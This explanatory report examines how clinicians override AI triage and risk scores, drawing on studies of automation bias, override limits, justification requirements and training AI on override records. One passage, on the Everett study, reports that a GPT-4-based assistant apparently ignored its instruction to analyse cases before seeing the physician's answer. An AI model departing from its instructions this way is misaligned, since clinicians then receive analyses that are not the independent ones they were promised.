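The headline is about the decline within a shift, but the fall from 68% to 30% happened over four weeks. Doctors might try a new system out of curiosity and then lose interest, however long their shifts are. Yesil attributes the decline within a shift to fatigue, but hours worked don't measure fatigue directly. Late in a shift, doctors may be finishing old cases instead of starting new ones, or the department may be more crowded. In Chan's study of admissions late in a shift, fatigue was probably not the cause.

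The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations. This suggests that they were sensibly choosing to use it where it was worth the effort. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so the system did not measurably speed up care, although it might have if doctors had used it more.

Override rates can be misleading because they leave out patients for whom doctors never open the tool. Suppose doctors open it for 80 of 100 patients early in their shifts and override it for 16, then open it for 20 of 100 late in their shifts and override it for 2. The override rate falls from 20% to 10%, which looks like growing trust, but the number of patients for whom doctors follow the tool's advice falls from 64 to 18.

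### Does AI triage cause more false alarms?

*AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*, a summary by Yesil (2026), reported that AI triage could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits while causing 45 to 120 more false alarms. The figures come from the review by Ashour and colleagues, which presents them as calculations from assumed conditions rather than counts from real departments.

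Ashour and colleagues used published accuracy figures for several tools to calculate how changes in sensitivity and specificity affect the number of critically ill patients found and the number of false alarms. For example, if 5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, raising sensitivity by four percentage points finds 20 more of the 500 critically ill patients, and lowering specificity by one point adds 95 false alarms among the other 9,500. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, they assumed a figure, typically 5% to 10%.

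The worst combination of their figures is 120 extra false alarms for 12 fewer misses, or ten false alarms per miss avoided. A hospital that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should accept even that trade. A crowded department might not accept it, because each false alarm can delay someone else's care.

These calculations also assume that nurses follow every recommendation, because they use the tool's own sensitivity and specificity. In practice, nurses can override both false alarms and correct warnings. In the departments that Taylor and colleagues studied, nurses found more critically ill patients while giving fewer patients an urgent level, the opposite of the predicted increase in false alarms. A different tool or threshold could produce a different result.

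The accuracy results are stronger, though most come from past records. Across four studies of adults, including the one by Raita and colleagues, the models had an average area under the curve of 0.874 for predicting critical illness. In each study, the model's area under the curve was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of the usual triage method. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of such models, all of which used past records. Only five tested the model on outside data, and only three reported calibration. A hospital that adopts one of these models often can't tell in advance how many false alarms its own nurses will face.

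### How clinicians respond to sepsis warnings

Researchers have more data on how clinicians respond to TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) studied its use at five hospitals. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Most medication alerts get much less attention.

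*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between groups of nurses. Clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the signs of sepsis are clear or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve a patient's chances even without the alert. Adjusting for severity helps only as far as the records capture these differences.

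The analysis also included only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so every dismissal it counted was a mistake. Clinicians presumably dismissed many other alerts correctly, sparing patients unnecessary antibiotics and tests. The study suggests that ignoring a correct alert is dangerous, but it can't show whether clinicians would do better by confirming more alerts overall.

### Which incentives did these studies measure?

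None of these studies measured how an incentive changed clinicians' decisions. The only money any of them measured went to the hospitals. Levin and colleagues found that revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, as the number of visits rose by 9.6%. Operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs stay fixed when it treats more patients, but by only $0.9 million if each visit costs the same as before. The tool produced these gains only if it caused the extra visits, some of which might have happened anyway as patients returned after the pandemic.

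A crowded hospital has a financial reason to want nurses to accept low-urgency recommendations, because sending patients to fast track frees up beds. The nurses get no share of the money, but a manager could pressure them to accept the recommendations. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

A trial would have to keep the tool the same and change only what happens to nurses when they agree or disagree with it. For example, it could randomly assign nurses to one of four conditions:

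- Nobody sees the nurse's override rate.
- A supervisor sees the override rate but does not know whether the overrides were right.
- The nurse earns a bonus based on how well their triage levels match patients' later needs.
- The nurse has to explain any override that lowers a patient's level.

The second condition would test image concerns, the third would test pay for accuracy, and the fourth would test the burden of asking permission. Liability would be harder to test because a hospital can't randomly vary the law, but it could vary whether a nurse must attend a review after a missed case. In every condition, researchers would need to count upward and downward overrides separately, because the overall override rate could stay the same while one kind replaced the other.

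Such a trial could be fairly quick if it measured only overrides. Detecting a rise in the override rate from 20% to 24% between two groups takes about 1,700 visits per group if every visit is independent. Visits handled by the same nurse tend to be similar, which might multiply that number by nine, to about 15,000. The New York study included nearly 47,000 visits over two months, enough to compare three groups.

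Finding out whether patients were better off would take much longer. A trial would need about 1,300 critically ill patients per group to detect a change like the one Taylor and colleagues reported, in which the share of these patients triaged to level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. If critically ill patients make up 3% of visits, each group would need more than 43,000 visits, before allowing for differences between nurses.

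A planned project in California might be large enough. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a tool that Sax's team plans to introduce at 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments. The team will measure how quickly critically ill patients get care, how well staff identify patients for the fast track, and how long patients stay. These measures would show whether the tool helps, but the plan doesn't mention varying what nurses stand to gain or lose by overriding it.

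## How can hospitals prevent harmful overrides without losing useful ones?

Hospitals that discourage every override risk over-reliance, in which clinicians follow an algorithm's advice when it is wrong. Doctors in experiments have often followed wrong advice even without pressure from an employer. Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's predictions has made them more willing to use it. Asking clinicians for their own estimate before they see the algorithm's has helped in some studies but not in others. Requiring a written reason for each override can change behavior a lot, but it may discourage good overrides along with bad ones. Feedback on overrides is more informative about groups than individuals, because even 200 overrides provide little information about one clinician's skill.

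### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight patients. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both patients whose suggested diagnosis was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not significantly affect their diagnoses.

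Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who were wrong both times as susceptible to bad advice, but two cases are too few to tell who is susceptible. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right, close to the actual figures of 28% for each. Nobody diagnosed the patients without advice, so some physicians might have made the same mistakes on their own.

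Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, did measure how well clinicians do alone. They asked 259 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were each contributing to acute respiratory failure in past hospital patients. Each clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. The researchers picked out 28 predictions that were nearly always wrong. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The table shows how clinicians did on the diagnoses those 28 predictions covered.

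| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but it also changed which errors clinicians made. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by 35% compared with no AI, a statistically significant increase. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it didn't mean that.

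About half of the conditions were present. In 100 such diagnoses, clinicians who saw the message would miss three or four more conditions than clinicians without AI and raise about three fewer false alarms. That is a bad trade for anyone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Hospital software would probably do even worse, because Jabbour and colleagues knew which predictions were wrong when they decided what to hide.

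Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that clinicians often don't notice bad advice even when they see what happens to their patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way.

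| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels harder to check. In the second experiment, they treated an average of 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those treated recovered. The treatment seems effective unless these patients are compared with the six or seven untreated ones, who recovered just as often. Similarly, a doctor who admits every patient with a high score never learns how many would have been fine at home.

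These physicians had good reason to trust the AI at first because they knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the labels may have been sensible, and they advise caution in applying the results to real practice. But the experiments suggest that clinicians won't reliably discover a faulty score by observing patients one at a time.

### Letting clinicians adjust a score within limits

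Clinicians who distrust a score may accept it if they can correct some of what look like its mistakes, and limiting the size of each correction prevents large errors. In the first of three studies that followed up on their experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict how high-school students had ranked on a math test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most of them chose between using their own predictions and those of a statistical model. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles.

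The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In the second study, which had 816 online workers, 47% of those who could not change the model's predictions chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten percentiles and 68% of those limited to two. Those who chose the model with a limit of ten moved its predictions by only five percentiles on average.

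The third study measured accuracy in a second round, after people had seen how well they did in the first. People who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own predictions. People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But people randomly offered limited adjustment were also more accurate than those offered free adjustment.

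Participants in these studies saw the same facts as the model, so limiting their changes could not stop them from using valuable extra information. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a hospital admits patients whose risk is above 4.8% and lets doctors change the model's estimate by up to three percentage points. A doctor can raise a 3% estimate to 6% and admit the patient. But a doctor can raise a 1% estimate only to 4%, which is too low to admit the patient, even if a decisive fact missing from the model makes the true risk 40%. The hospitals that let nurses change an AI's triage rating by only one level have a similar problem.

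A hospital could keep its limit on overrides for ordinary disagreements but lift it for clinicians who can name a decisive fact that the score does not use. This would protect patients in broken-leg cases, but the limit would soon have little effect if clinicians could always find such a fact.

### Recording the clinician's estimate first

Someone who sees advice before forming an opinion may look mainly for evidence that supports the advice. Asking clinicians to write down an estimate before they see the score should make them examine the patient more independently. It also gives the hospital a record of whether the score changed their minds.

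In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray, while the other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65% of the time. Recording an answer first did not measurably slow people down.

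However, the radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy was 90% for them, 91% for the other group, and 94% for the AI alone.

Whether this design helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the findings experts agree on most, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

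Other experiments have had better results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who got an AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who got no advice were the least. Physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice immediately, apparently because they examined the case and the AI's reasoning more thoroughly.

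In *The Devil's Advocate*, thirty experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Making their own diagnosis before receiving advice helped them with cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on difficult ones. The researchers think experts resist advice that contradicts their stated opinion because it threatens their professional identity.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 customized for the purpose. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85% overall. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after, which was not significantly different from the other group's score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most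 to patients, the group that saw the analysis first scored about 9% better.

These physicians were much more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. After seeing the AI's analysis, those who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. One possible reason is that the AI commented on their reasoning and showed where its analysis differed from theirs, whereas the radiologists saw only its conclusions and confidence levels.

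The physicians also seemed to influence the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A hospital using a language model this way should withhold the clinician's estimate until the model has produced its own. A score with fixed inputs such as vital signs does not have this problem.

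A hospital could reasonably try having clinicians record their own estimates before seeing scores that are often wrong, but the evidence is too mixed to require this everywhere. The hospital should probably also hide those first estimates from supervisors, since people are more reluctant to change their answers when someone is watching.

### Asking for a reason or a second opinion

Having to write down a reason takes time and may embarrass a clinician who doesn't have a good one. The best evidence that this requirement changes clinicians' behavior comes from antibiotic prescribing rather than risk scores. In a randomized trial at 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, some clinicians had to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that usually doesn't need one. Others received emails comparing their prescribing with that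 of the best performers.

MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to justify it, and from 19.9% to 3.7% among those who received the emails. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the justifications account for a drop of about seven percentage points and the emails for about five.

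Nearly all the prescriptions that the trial targeted were mistakes, so reducing them was an improvement, but overrides are a mix of right and wrong decisions. Suppose clinicians make 100 overrides and 60 are wrong, creating 20 more mistakes than they correct. If a new form leads clinicians to give up half of their overrides at random, 20 right ones and 30 wrong ones remain, and the net damage falls from 20 mistakes to 10. But if 60 of the 100 were right, the same form would cut the net benefit from 20 corrected mistakes to 10. A hospital therefore needs a rough idea of how often its clinicians' overrides are right before it makes overriding harder.

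A form asking clinicians to explain an override works better if wrong overrides are harder to justify than right ones. They may not be, because a poor override may fit a stock phrase, as many did in the Boston study of kidney warnings, and a sound one may depend on how the patient looked, which can be harder to put into words.

A second reviewer can reject poor reasons, but helps only if they can tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose again that 40 of 100 overrides are right. A reviewer who approves 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones lets through 28 right and 24 wrong, turning a net loss of 20 into a net gain of 4. A reviewer who approves half of the right overrides and half of the wrong ones does no better than the form.

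Reviewers should ideally judge the patient's risk before they see the score or the clinician's conclusion. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, advice misled physicians about as often when they thought it came from a colleague as when they thought it came from an AI, so a reviewer who sees the clinician's conclusion first may simply agree with it. Independent review takes longer, so an emergency department might reserve it for downward overrides that can wait, such as sending home a patient with a high score, and let clinicians make urgent upward overrides immediately.

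### Judging the process instead of the outcome

A sound override can end badly. Suppose a doctor sends home 100 high-scoring patients whose true risk is 2%, in a hospital where admission is worthwhile only when the risk is above 4.8%. All 100 decisions are right, but about two of the patients will have the event that the score predicts. If the hospital investigates only bad outcomes, it will question those two good decisions and overlook another doctor's careless decisions that happened to end well. The first doctor will learn to stop overriding high scores.

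Hospitals can instead review a random sample of overrides and ask whether the clinician examined the patient, checked the score's inputs and had relevant information that the score lacked. Reviewers should not know the outcome, because a decision is easier to criticize when they know the patient later had a heart attack.

Experiments give only modest support for this kind of accountability. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reviews earlier studies in which judging people by outcomes usually had bad side effects, while judging them by their process could help. The benefit seemed limited to tasks that require weighing several pieces of information. People who had to account for their process also used irrelevant information more often, which could lead clinicians to override scores for poor reasons.

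Their own experiments found no benefit from making people explain their judgments. In the first, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. After some randomly chosen judgments, one group had to explain their reasoning well enough for another person to reach the same answer. This group was neither more nor less accurate than the others. A second experiment used a task in which weighing the features should have worked better, and again accuracy did not change.

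Explaining a judgment did lower people's confidence in it, which could help an overconfident doctor but could also make a doctor with a sound reason give in to the score. The participants had less at stake than a clinician facing a review, since a good explanation only improved their chance of winning a €50 voucher. Avoiding punishing clinicians for bad luck is therefore a stronger reason to judge their process than making them more accurate.

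### Grading overrides as a group

Hospitals still need outcome data to tell whether overrides help. They should evaluate many overrides together, but separate upward from downward ones because the two must meet different standards. Suppose a doctor has made 200 overrides in a hospital with the same break-even risk of 4.8%.

| | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 160 | 40 |
| Patients with an event within 30 days | 8 (5.0%) | 1 (2.5%) |
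| Plausible range for the true risk (95% interval) | 2.6% to 9.6% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| Worthwhile if the true risk is | above 4.8% | below 4.8% |

Neither half of the record shows that the doctor's overrides are worthwhile, although both look acceptable. If the true risk of the patients the doctor moved upward is 2.6%, the doctor will admit about 37 patients needlessly for each one who needed admission, which is far too many by the hospital's standard. If the true risk is 9.6%, the doctor will admit only about nine needlessly for each one who needed it, and the overrides are very valuable.

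The downward overrides are even less conclusive. If the patients' true risk were exactly 4.8%, there would still be a 14% chance that none of the 40 had an event. The doctor would need about 62 downward overrides in a row without an event before the hospital could be fairly confident that the risk was below 4.8%. Waiting that long to correct a careless doctor would be dangerous, so the hospital has to review how the doctor makes these decisions in the meantime.

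Combining all the doctors' overrides gives a clearer answer. Suppose the department's doctors made 3,200 upward overrides, and 96 of those patients (3%) had an event. The plausible range is now only 2.4% to 3.6%, so on average these admissions are not worthwhile. The hospital can then use the doctors' stated reasons to find the admissions that are worthwhile. If 800 of the overrides were made because a patient's troponin was changing, and 64 of those patients had an event, the risk in that group was 8%. The other 2,400 patients had 32 events, a risk of 1.3%. The hospital should keep admitting patients with changing troponin, and preferably add the change to the score, while asking doctors to reconsider their other reasons.

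Since treatment and extra procedures can distort such figures, the hospital should choose outcomes that depend as little as possible on the decision to admit. It should also report how similar patients fared without an override. The physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues saw every outcome but never saw a summary comparing treated with untreated patients. Such a summary might have shown them that the drug was useless. Clinicians might not act on a summary, however. In the experiment by Thiele and Jackson, feedback on accuracy did not make people use a hiring formula more.

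### Who should see the records?

A hospital needs records of overrides to give clinicians feedback, but keeping those records can also distort decisions. Clinicians who know that a supervisor will see their override rate may start following the score to look obedient or overriding it to look confident.

In the antibiotic trial, emails sent to the clinicians themselves reduced inappropriate prescribing. A hospital could similarly send each clinician a private report on their own overrides, with a warning about how uncertain it is. But if the hospital presents the clinicians who override least as the best performers, the others will probably override less too, whether or not their overrides were helping patients.

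A small quality team could study the whole department's records without names, as in the troponin example. Supervisors could receive a named record only when it crosses a limit the hospital set in advance, such as several downward overrides with no documented examination. Singh and colleagues would give supervisors more information, through a dashboard showing which clinicians lack skill in which areas, so that those clinicians can get help. This could work well for training, but clinicians may stop giving honest reasons for their overrides if the dashboard also affects their pay or promotion.

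A patient's lawyer may obtain override records even if the hospital keeps them confidential, and a clinician who expects this may write the reason for an override with the lawyer in mind.

### Training AI on overrides

Singh and colleagues want to use override records to train clinical AI. Developers already train language models on human preferences by asking people which of two answers is better. An override provides a similar comparison, because the clinician preferred a different action to the one the software recommended. The clinician is also an expert, and later records may show what happened to the patient.

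The difficulty is that clinicians often override a recommendation without thinking it is wrong. Suppose software recommends that primary-care clinicians start a certain heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they don't feel able to start it themselves. Software trained on the majority's choices would learn to stop recommending the drug, even if it is the best treatment. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area:

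*weight* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *κ*,

where *κ* is the clinician's estimated skill, from 0 to 1, *β*₀ is the weight that everyone gets and *β*₁ is the extra weight for skill. In a simplified version, each clinician casts a weighted vote. If the 35 who refer have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15 a skill of 0.9, then with a *β*₀ of 0.1 and a *β*₁ of 1, the 15 win by 15 to 10.5. But with a *β*₀ of 2, they lose by 77 to 43.5, so the correction works only if skill counts for enough.

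The proposed method also depends on measuring skill correctly. It estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the current model predicts their choices. A doctor who often overrides the model because they notice information it lacks would therefore look unskilled, and the model would learn less from the overrides that could improve it most. Singh and colleagues recognize that the method is circular and would reject a trained model if the actions it recommends tend to lead to worse outcomes. That check requires careful adjustment for how ill the patients were, because doctors treat sicker patients differently.

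Incentives create a similar problem. When a clinic earns money for each visit, referring the heart-failure patient brings in revenue and protects the clinician from blame, while no one is penalized for delaying treatment. A model trained on those decisions would learn to recommend referrals. Singh and colleagues would include the payment contract among the model's inputs and train it in settings where payment depends on patients reaching health targets. But if every clinician in the data has the same contract, the model can't separate the contract's effect from the clinicians' judgment. Payment for reaching targets can also distort the records, as it did with English blood-pressure readings.

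Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect on a chest-pain score. Suppose doctors admit 60% of one type of patient, whose true risk is only 1%, because a similar case once led to a lawsuit. A model trained to match the doctors' usual choice would recommend admitting all of these patients. Doctors who followed it would admit even more of them. The override rate would fall, and the hospital might conclude the model had improved.

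Such a mistake can be hard to undo. If a model stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so the records contain no evidence that the model should start again. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an organization discourages referrals to cardiologists. The model learns to suggest fewer referrals, some patients who need one get worse, and nobody connects this with the missing suggestion. Singh and colleagues propose checking the model against guidelines and occasionally testing recommendations it no longer makes.

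Their method came out of work at their own company, and they have not yet reported whether it improves recommendations. In the meantime, hospitals can learn from overrides by adding to a score only those reasons for overriding that predict later events, rather than training software to imitate the overrides. Hospitals would probably add a changing troponin level, for example, but not a doctor's fear of being sued.
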